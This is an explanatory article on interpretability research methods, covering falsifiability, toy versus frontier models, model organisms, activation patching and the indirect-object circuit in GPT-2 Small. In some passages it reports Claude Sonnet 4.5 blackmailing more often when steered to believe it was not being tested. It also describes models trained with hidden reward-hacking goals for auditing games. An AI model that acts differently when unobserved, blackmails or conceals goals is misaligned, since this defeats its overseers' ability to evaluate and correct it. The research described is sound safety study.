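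The work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that often recognised tests, began with this kind of exploration. The researchers steered the model towards believing it was in real use to see what would happen, and found that it blackmailed more often in a test scenario. Aiming for a high blackmail rate would have spoiled the measurement, because the point was to learn how the model behaved when it did not suspect a test. Aiming only to stop the model from mentioning tests would not have been enough either, because many steering vectors did that without changing the blackmail rate. The researchers had to explore further to understand why other vectors did change it.

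Christina Lu led another project under Lindsey, which started from the question "What is the Assistant?" The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to how much the model was acting as an assistant. Only then could they ask something testable, such as whether holding the model at a high value on this direction would make it harder to manipulate. The DeepMind authors say the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had tried to define proxy tasks at the start. Under a strict two-week limit with one two-week extension, they would have had to stop after four weeks, possibly before they found the direction.

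The DeepMind researchers nevertheless expect that few of their readers can work like this. Lindsey's team is often among the first to study the internals of a new frontier model, and it has private data such as transcripts from training. With so much unexamined material, even undirected work has a good chance of finding something. They also credit the team with unusually good judgement about which leads to follow. Less experienced researchers may be able to get some of that judgement from mentors, since Lu did her project through a mentoring programme, but access to new models and private training data is harder to share.

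## Turning a hunch into a testable hypothesis

Exploration produces hunches, such as "this head handles names". A hunch becomes a testable hypothesis once the researcher can say what it predicts, on which inputs, and what result would refute it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a statement is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible result could refute it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

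The hunch "this head handles names" is hard to refute. If the head also attends to verbs, it may handle verbs too, and if removing it changes little, it may handle names in some other situation. The table gives a stronger version of the claim, specific to GPT-2 Small and the "John and Mary" task. The percentages are illustrative.

| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | This head handles names | This head copies the recipient's name into the prediction |
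| Inputs | Unstated | Prompts in which two people appear and one gives something to the other |
| Prediction | Unstated | Replacing the head's output with its average over prompts with other names cuts the logit difference between the two names by at least 30%. On prompts that call for "is" or "are", it changes the difference between those words by less than 5% |
| Refuting result | None | A smaller cut, or a similar effect on "is" and "are" |

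The strong version still assumes that other components won't make up for the one researchers remove. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda cites the original study of this task as proof that such compensation, called self-repair, can happen. If removing the component has only a small effect, self-repair might be the reason. But a researcher who mentions self-repair only after a disappointing result has made the claim unfalsifiable again, so the plan needs a check for it from the start.

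Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, strengthen a claim about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as curves. At first, the claim is that these neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function, which is too vague to test. A slightly better version predicts that such neurons exist, but they could exist even if the network never used them. A better one predicts that removing them lowers accuracy. The final version predicts that accuracy drops in proportion to how selective the removed neuron is, and that the drop appears on inputs containing its feature, so removing curve neurons should hurt performance on round objects. It also includes a rival explanation, that the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons. If so, removing such a direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

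Even the final version has a gap. Leavitt and Morcos say it tests separately whether selective neurons are necessary and whether they are sufficient, but both of its experiments remove something from a trained network. Elsewhere in the paper, they explain that removing single neurons can't settle either question, because the network learned to work with those neurons present. Their earlier study avoided this problem by penalising selectivity during training, and found that the networks largely didn't need selectivity.

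### Experiments that separate rival explanations

A correct prediction does little to support a hypothesis if a rival explanation makes the same prediction. Nanda advises researchers to choose experiments whose results would differ a lot depending on which hypothesis is true.

In "John and Mary went shopping, and John handed the milk to", Mary is both the recipient and the second person named. A head that copied the second name would pass every test on prompts like this. Changing the opening to "Mary and John" puts Mary first but keeps her as the recipient, so the results can distinguish a head that copies the recipient's name from one that copies the second name.

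Bayes' rule gives the effect of a result on the odds between explanations A and B:

new odds = old odds × P(result if A is true) / P(result if B is true)

Suppose a researcher gives A a 25% chance and B a 75% chance, which is odds of 1 to 3. The result has probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true. Then

new odds = (1/3) × (0.8/0.2) = 4/3

A is now ahead, but its probability is only 4/7, or about 57%. This is after a good experiment, whose result was four times as likely under A as under B. Another independent result of the same strength would raise A to 84%. Running nearly the same experiment again would add much less, because the researcher could already guess the result. This is why Nanda recommends using different kinds of evidence.

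If the result's probability under B had been 0.7, the probability of A would have risen only from 25% to about 28%, even though A had predicted the result. The calculation also leaves out any explanation the researcher hasn't thought of.

### The charge of relying on intuition

Leavitt and Morcos, then at Facebook AI Research, argued that interpretability research relied too much on intuition. They complained that researchers trusted attractive pictures, rarely stated clear hypotheses, and often didn't check that a method measured anything the network used. They advised researchers to be more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels.

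In one of their cases, Adebayo and colleagues reset all of a model's learned parameters and found that many methods for making saliency maps still produced nearly identical maps. Maps from an edge detector, which uses no model at all, were often very similar too. Another case is a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Other researchers removed it with minimal effect on the network's ability to judge sentiment, although it was natural to assume that the network depended on it.

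These cases show that intuitive methods can fail, but they are poor evidence of how common such failures were, because Leavitt and Morcos chose them as examples of failure. Both cases also predate most of the work on circuits in language models.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that newer causal and mechanistic research meets the standard better, with hypotheses that are "weakly to moderately falsifiable". They still object that changing a feature often affects several behaviours, that the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and that several features may seem to control the same behaviour.

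They illustrate a related problem with an imaginary translation model. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article "el" could therefore represent either doctors or men. Only inputs unlike the training data, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor, would reveal which.

Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none passes all three. Sparse autoencoders get "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction but fail on reproducibility. Probing passes on reproducibility and gets "maybe" for the other two. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they do not rate circuit analysis separately.

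### Setting a pass mark in advance

A researcher can make a claim harder to explain away if it fails by choosing a numerical pass mark before the analysis. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this for a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, which he trained to track nested brackets. He wrote a specification of how the model worked and set four tests for the specification. He then applied it unchanged to four more models with the same design, which shared the first model's input and output weights but had all the weights in between trained separately.

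| What the test compares | Pass mark | First model | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (a measure of difference) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three of four passed |
| Weights, after alignment (largest mean squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching a component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Predicted and measured loss after removing a component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same measurement as the row above |

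The first model narrowly failed the test on output probabilities, and McCann reported the failure instead of loosening the threshold. The three tests it passed provided very little evidence, as he also acknowledges. He had built the specification from the trained model's own weights, so the difference between the two sets of weights was bound to be zero. He had also predicted the effects of interventions with integrated gradients, a method whose results must equal the measured effects apart from small numerical errors.

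McCann had originally planned to write the specification by hand and predict the effects with attribution patching, a quicker approximation. When he tried attribution patching, its predictions correlated negatively with the measurements in three of five models, so he replaced it. He kept the pass mark at 0.99, but the first model could no longer fail the test. A researcher therefore has to decide in advance both the threshold and how to calculate the number, and check that a wrong explanation would fail. McCann did run such a check on output probabilities, where a deliberately damaged copy of the model scored 977 times worse.

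The tests were more informative on the other models, where clear failures led McCann to a new hypothesis. He proposed that separately trained models compute the same function, but with their internal directions rotated at random relative to one another. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another's activations less accurately than always predicting their average would, but applying a single rotation first recovered most of the lost accuracy. He found the same in nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model.

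One of his results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Before any rotation, about 98% of the autoencoders' dictionary directions had a close match in the other model. In Pythia-70m, the average best match had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, even the best match among 4,000 directions should have a similarity of only about 0.2. Perhaps the autoencoders began training from the same random values and stayed close to them. Training them from different starting values would test this.

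### Keeping exploration and confirmation apart

Researchers who prefer to explore first can reply that a preset pass mark is only as good as the metric behind it. Setting one too early could lead a researcher to carefully measure an unproven metric, which Olah and Jermyn call "Cargo-Cult Science" in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, and want researchers to use it to form hypotheses and then test them. A researcher can explore freely, then write down a dated claim and its predictions, and test them on prompts that were not used to form the claim.

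Nanda recommends tracking which results came before the claim and which came after. Someone who has already seen a result can adjust the claim to fit it, so that result can't test the claim. In the Othello project, Nanda got the idea of relabelling the pieces from the examples that activated neuron 1393, so those examples could not also test it. The linear probes he trained afterwards could have failed, so their success was better evidence.

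### The group-operations reversal

Another of Nanda's projects shows the limits of predicting results. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied small networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. Their main example was the 120 permutations, or ways of shuffling, of five items. The network receives two permutations, *a* and *b*, and must output the permutation *ab* that has the same effect as doing both.

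Nanda developed an idea of Sam Marks's into a full algorithm before the team had its key results. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(*g*) to each permutation *g* so that multiplying matrices matches combining permutations, meaning ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). The network would look up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiply them, and score each possible answer *c* by

score(*c*) = tr(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*)⁻¹)

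where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When *c* = *ab*, the product is the identity matrix, which gives the highest possible score.

The evidence looked strong. Scores from two representations, one using 4×4 matrices and the other single numbers, explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The input weights used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, which is exactly 16 for the matrices plus 1 for the single numbers. The team recovered ρ(*ab*) from the hidden layer almost perfectly. Removing the 4×4 part of it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing directions that the algorithm didn't use made no difference.

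Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found a different algorithm. They saw that the values going into individual neurons clustered at a few levels. Each level corresponded to a coset, which in the simplest case is the set of all permutations that move a particular item to a particular place.

Suppose a neuron tests whether *ab*, the product of two permutations, moves item 1 to place 5. One permutation moves item 1 to an intermediate place, and the other then moves the item in some place to place 5. The product moves item 1 to place 5 exactly when those two places are the same. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the network codes the five places as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracts one code from the other, so zero means the places match. There are 25 such tests, one for each combination of item and place, and their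 results together identify *ab*.

Those 25 answers, written as ones and zeros, are also the entries of a 5×5 matrix that represents *ab*. This matrix splits into a constant part and the 4×4 representation that Chughtai and colleagues found. A network could therefore contain ρ(*ab*) without multiplying two matrices. Stander and colleagues concluded that most of the earlier evidence fitted both explanations, and they found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond the single-number case.

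They also ran an experiment that supported their own account. The networks used ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero, so a neuron testing for zero misses half of the "no" cases. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should fix this. When they made the change in trained networks, the loss fell and accuracy stayed at 100%, which the matrix algorithm gave no reason to expect.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both accounts were incomplete. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and got qualitatively similar results. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but the original results supported it only weakly.

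Wu and colleagues proposed an account that combines representations with cosets and describes how the neurons work together. To test it, they wrote a program that uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. Using their explanation, the program proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. It proved no minimum for any of the networks using the coset explanation, but it also proved none for about half of them using Wu and colleagues' own. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

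Later theory supports part of Nanda's original idea. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a similar kind of network, each neuron almost always settles on a single basic representation. The proof covers networks that square their hidden values, so it doesn't directly apply to the ReLU networks in the dispute.

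Nanda now uses this case to warn that even complex predictions can come true for the wrong reasons. He had been very confident, and he made his prediction before the key results, so he could not have shaped it to fit them. But if those results had a probability of 0.9 under both explanations, they would not have changed the odds between them. Stander and colleagues found the rival explanation only by going back to the raw values of individual neurons, after several kinds of evidence had already agreed.

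## Choosing between toy models, small models and frontier models

When researchers choose a network to study, they have to weigh how much they can check against how closely the network resembles the systems people use. Researchers disagreed for more than a year about how small networks combine permutations, even though that was all the networks did and anyone could calculate the right answers. A language model does far more, and nobody has a list of right answers for it. The table compares five common choices.

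| Object of study | What researchers know in advance | Cost | What may fail to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network trained on one small task | The task, the right answer to every input, and often the relevant mathematics | Very low, so one person can train many copies | The algorithm, and the tidiness of a network with only one job |
| Small language model, such as GPT-2 Small | Many earlier findings about the same model | Low, since it runs on an ordinary computer | Anything that depends on abilities the model lacks, such as long written reasoning |
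| Model trained to be interpretable | That it is simple in some chosen way, such as having few connections | High for what the model can do | Its circuits, if ordinary models do the same task differently |
| Model organism, trained to have a known property | The property | Extra training, plus checks that the training worked | Success at finding the property, if the training left unusual traces |
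| Current large model | Very little about its internals | High, and often open only to the company that made it | Details that change in the next model |

### A toy network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. Modular addition wraps round like a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 60 + 70 gives 17. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They trained the network on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

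The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The algorithm they found inside the network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. It represents each number as a rotation of that many steps, where one step is 1/113 of a full turn, or about 3.19°. The numbers 60 and 70 become rotations of 191.2° and 223.0°, which add up to 414.2°. Because a full turn returns to the starting point, this is equivalent to a rotation of 54.2°, or 17 steps, which is 60 + 70 modulo 113.

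The network carries out these rotations with sines and cosines. It first turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* sets how many steps round the circle each unit takes. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers using the standard identities

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

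Finally, the network scores every possible answer *c* by

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. For each *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store, so the last step is only a weighted sum.

With a single value of *k*, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998. The network instead adds up the scores for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

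Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network clearly worse. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly hurting performance. If the account is right, the output should also depend on ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When they removed those ten directions, the network did worse than random guessing.

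The small network also let them watch the algorithm form. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network relied more and more on the five frequencies, while its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. That loss dropped suddenly afterwards, as training removed what the network had memorised. From accuracy alone, it would have seemed that the network learned the algorithm all at once.

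They caution that this network solves one simple task with a single circuit, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work. It also depended on knowing which mathematics to try. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) covers networks that learn modular multiplication. These had seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much messier algorithm, but only because the Fourier transform applied to them was suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With a transform based on these exponents, only a few frequencies matter, and the network is again adding on a circle. Researchers studying language models rarely have a theorem to suggest the right transform.

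### What has carried over from small models

Induction heads are the best-known finding to carry over from tiny networks to large ones. These attention heads continue repeated text. If "Neel Nanda" appeared earlier and the text has just reached "Neel" again, an induction head raises the logit of "Nanda". A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it. At the second "Neel", the induction head attends to "Nanda", which is marked as following "Neel", and predicts it. The mechanism therefore needs at least two layers.

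Nanda and his colleagues at Anthropic found induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Nanda later told The Inside View that a follow-up paper had looked at models of up to 13 billion parameters, and that he had since seen induction heads in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion. He called this one of the best vindications so far of studying tiny models. But the two-layer model was trained on ordinary text, so this is better evidence for studying small language models than for studying networks trained on arithmetic. It is also only one success, and nobody seems to have counted the findings from toy models that didn't carry over to larger ones.

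In the same interview, Nanda criticised research proposals to build elegant theories on toy models with no plan to check them on real language models. By 2025 he had stopped recommending projects on toy algorithmic tasks, including the kind he had made popular. He thought this work had already shown that networks trained on such tasks are sometimes interpretable, and he doubted that more detailed findings would generalise.

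GPT-2 Small avoids the problem of an artificial task, but its circuits are harder to describe. The "John and Mary" circuit only has to choose between two names, yet Gao points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that each of its attention heads has 64 separate channels.

### Training a model to have simpler circuits

Researchers can train a model to be easier to interpret instead of starting with an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places in the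 model, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept across many places.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well, freezing everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the task depended on it.

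The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes, such as single neurons or channels of an attention head, and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron's output is positive for a double mark and negative for a single mark. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text. The sign of the copied value determines which mark the model predicts.

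Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to mean that one list is inside another. Because the average falls as text is added, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on very long nested lists, and it did. This supports the explanation more strongly than the circuit's size does, because the explanation correctly predicted a surprising failure in the whole model. Such lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, but this is weaker evidence that those models count brackets in the same way, since other methods of counting could also fail on long lists.

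Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier. They have not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. On harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other work. They analysed circuits by hand for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple. They also accept that freezing the rest of the network at its average is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful.

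*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) partly addresses the concern about hand-picked circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70m, a small dense model.

To connect sparse models with existing ones, the OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect, and the team calls these results preliminary.

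### AlgZoo and the difficulty of very small networks

Even a tiny network can be hard to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the longest studying networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and must then give the position of the second-largest.

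| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Does ARC think it understands the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

By ARC's unusually strict standard, a good explanation must let someone estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. One way to judge such an estimate is to compare it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to beat, since running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random sequences would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

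To judge whether a network is fully understood, ARC measures how much its explanation leaves to coincidence, in bits. Checking a fact that could equally have gone either way adds one bit, and a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2¹¹ adds 11. In the explanation of the 10-parameter network, the signs and sizes of weights account for 14 bits, comparisons between pairs of coefficients for 4, and two places where coefficients match to within about 1 part in 2¹¹ for 22. ARC counts the network as fully understood because the total of 40 bits is plausibly no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights.

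For the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out roughly what several neurons compute. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Using this idea, the researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that reached 99% accuracy. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to their own, so they hadn't shown that the trained network does the task the same way. Their approximations were also less accurate for the more complicated neurons.

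ARC concludes that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models. Large language models can easily do the same tasks as these small networks, so ARC considers understanding the small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large ones. This seems right for the kind of full understanding ARC wants. The argument applies less to partial understanding, which researchers have found useful in much larger models.

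Working on small networks may also prepare researchers poorly for large ones, because small networks have so little room to keep separate computations apart. Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of nonzero weights, larger models were more capable and easier to interpret. Starting small saves compute, but the smallest network is not always the easiest to explain.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) later described a method that works out how a network's weights transform its inputs, and that outperforms sampling on wide networks with random weights. ARC's challenge, however, is about trained weights, where the structure that needs explaining comes from training.

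### The case for studying large models

The Google DeepMind team recommends that open-ended projects start in a "robustly useful setting", meaning one that looks valuable from several points of view. Its examples in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* include how reasoning models compute, and deception in deployed models. The team excludes toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and constructed model organisms from these settings because it thinks they are so artificial that a researcher could easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It still thinks great projects on such models are possible, but expects them to have a more convincing proxy task and North Star (the real goal the project is meant to bring closer).

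Part of the argument for studying larger models is that small models lack many important behaviours. GPT-2 Small can't recognise a safety test and change its behaviour in response, so it has no circuit for this that researchers could study. Standard techniques can also fail on newer models. A reasoning model writes a long text before answering and picks each token partly at random, and gradient-based methods can't trace effects through these random choices.

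Large models are expensive to study, even for their owners. The DeepMind team reports that its more elaborate internal methods were expensive to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most outside researchers can't see the internals of such models, so they have to use models with published weights.

The team also thinks that most findings about today's models will not be directly useful for future ones, and are valuable mainly as evidence about which methods work. This weakens the case for always using the largest model available. A method's failure on a small model can also be informative, as long as that model shows the behaviour the method is meant to explain.

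In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues for starting with small models and working up to larger ones. He thinks better measures of interpretability could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Researchers would learn a lot from studying it about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. They might also find patterns that recur in many models and use them to design methods that need less compute, so the sparse-training method could be valuable even if it never scales to frontier models.

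Gao's plan depends on those patterns recurring in larger models. Induction heads do recur, and the bracket trick suggests that sparse and dense models may share other patterns. Researchers can't learn how a much more capable model hides a goal by studying one of GPT-1's size, but they could develop methods for finding out. The choice of model also depends on how soon the results have to be useful, which is part of the wider dispute over whether to aim for usefulness or full understanding.

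### Model organisms and the hidden-goal game

When researchers claim to have found a hidden goal in a deployed model, there is no known answer to check the claim against. Model organisms solve this problem because the people who trained them know what they put in.

Marks and colleagues (2025) used this in an auditing game. They trained a language model to have a hidden goal and gave it to four teams of researchers who didn't know the goal. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high training scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what the developers intended. According to *AuditBench* (2026), three of the four teams found the goal.

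It matters that the teams don't know the hidden goal, because people who know it can find signs of it almost anywhere. The game also tests understanding more directly than measures such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, because a plausible but wrong account of the goal counts as a failure. But four teams and one hidden goal are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed on other models, or to rank their tools reliably.

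The model also has to be hard enough to audit. *AuditBench* notes that a model that freely admits its aims is trivial to catch and a poor stand-in for one that conceals them. It extends the approach to a range of hidden behaviours and varies how strongly the models resist questioning, so researchers can compare tools across many cases.

Even a model that conceals its goal well may be unrealistic in other ways. For example, researchers can implant a goal by training the model on synthetic documents, which might leave an unusual pattern in the activations. A tool that relies on that pattern could do very well in the game but miss a goal that arose during ordinary training.

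*How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore proposes comparing each organism with the model it came from. The organism should reliably show the intended behaviour and remain about as capable as the original. The paper also proposes checking whether its written reasoning and activations still look natural. According to the paper, Marks and colleagues reported how often their model showed the intended behaviour but none of the other listed properties. Their result could still hold for more natural models, but the missing measurements would make that easier to judge.

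The DeepMind team recommends model organisms for testing a method against a known answer, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites the auditing game as a proxy task that measures real understanding. The team advises against model organisms only as a starting place for open-ended exploration, although its list of settings suggests a more negative view.

### Debugging on the smallest model first

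Nanda's advice to test code on a small model first applies whichever model a project studies. A small model from the same family as the target model is usually best because it is likely to use the same tokenizer and chat format.

The small model doesn't need to show the behaviour under study, because the correct results of some checks are known in advance. In activation patching, replacing a run's activations with copies of themselves should leave the output unchanged. If two prompts have the same number of tokens, replacing one prompt's residual stream at every position in one layer with the other's should produce the other prompt's output. If either check fails, the code has a bug.

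Once the checks pass on the small model, the researcher can repeat them on the target model with a few prompts before starting the full experiment. If the effect then appears in only one of the two models, the cause is more likely to be a difference between the models than a mistake in the code.

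## What a causal intervention shows

A good probe score doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe detects. In the "John and Mary" example, a probe on the last token might detect whether the text mentions shops or an office, but the model would predict "Mary" either way.

Interpreting a component from its weights also doesn't show how it affects the model's behaviour. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, searched the weights of four chat models for neurons and other components that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true" and "lie". They then changed these components' activations while the models judged whether statements were true. Only one or two components in each model reliably supported the right verdict. Some of the others had no effect, and some pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

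Finding out what a model uses therefore takes an intervention. For example, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies models that say a word after being told not to. It first found that failures and successes differed in the late layers, then used activation patching on 250 prompts to test whether those layers caused the failures.

### Activation patching step by step

The causal-abstraction tradition calls activation patching an interchange intervention, and other researchers call it causal tracing. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

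1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "John and Mary went to the shops, and John handed the milk to", and save its activations. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3.0.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which Mary hands over the milk. The right answer is now "John", and the same difference is −2.0.
3. Choose a component, such as the output of one attention head at the last token.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace that component's activation with the one saved from the clean run. Let all the later layers compute as usual.
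5. Measure the logit difference again. Suppose it is 1.0.

The normalised effect is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the swap closed:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.0 − (−2.0)) / (3.0 − (−2.0)) = 3/5 = 0.6

An effect of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Values can also fall below 0 or above 1.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component's clean activation already reflects everything that earlier layers did with the clean prompt, so an effect of 0.6 doesn't mean that the head itself contributes 60% of the result. If head A feeds head B and only B affects the output directly, restoring either one could give an effect of 1, and the two effects would add up to 2.

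Researchers usually repeat the swap for many components. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to individual heads and MLPs. The most specific version is path patching, in which the changed activation reaches only one chosen later component. This can show whether a head affects another head directly or through other components in between.

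### The indirect-object circuit

The "John and Mary" task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which calls it indirect object identification because the missing name is the indirect object of the verb. The prompts were made by putting random names, places and objects into 15 sentence templates. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small had an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right and wrong names, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

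They traced the circuit backwards from the logits with path patching. The three heads with the largest positive direct effect seemed to copy the recipient's name. To test this, they calculated from the weights what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the top five predicted tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for the heads that steer these three towards the right name, and the heads that those depend on.

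| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Mark the token after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same using the previous-token heads' marks |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction |
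| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Have the largest direct effects once the name movers are gone |

Together, these 26 heads detect the repeated name, exclude it and output the other one. If that is right, repeating Mary's name as well should make the model err more often. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary in the middle of the prompt, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

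### Restoring and corrupting

The worked example restored a clean activation in a corrupted run, which roughly tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour. Researchers can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run, which roughly tests whether the component is necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda show why restoring a component and corrupting it can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters. If the model needs both components A and B, corrupting A breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If either component is enough, restoring A recovers the behaviour, but corrupting A does nothing because B is still intact. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, is therefore wrong to conclude from an unchanged output that the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere, since A may hold half of what the model needs.

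Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that restoring and corrupting measure different quantities. They call the gap an interaction, meaning that a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is processing. Suppose that corrupting the head from the worked example lowers the clean logit difference only from 3.0 to 2.5. Then

interaction = effect of corrupting − effect of restoring = (3.0 − 2.5) − (1.0 − (−2.0)) = −2.5

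One of the real name movers, head 9.9, behaves much like this. Restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head, but corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.294, the twelfth largest.

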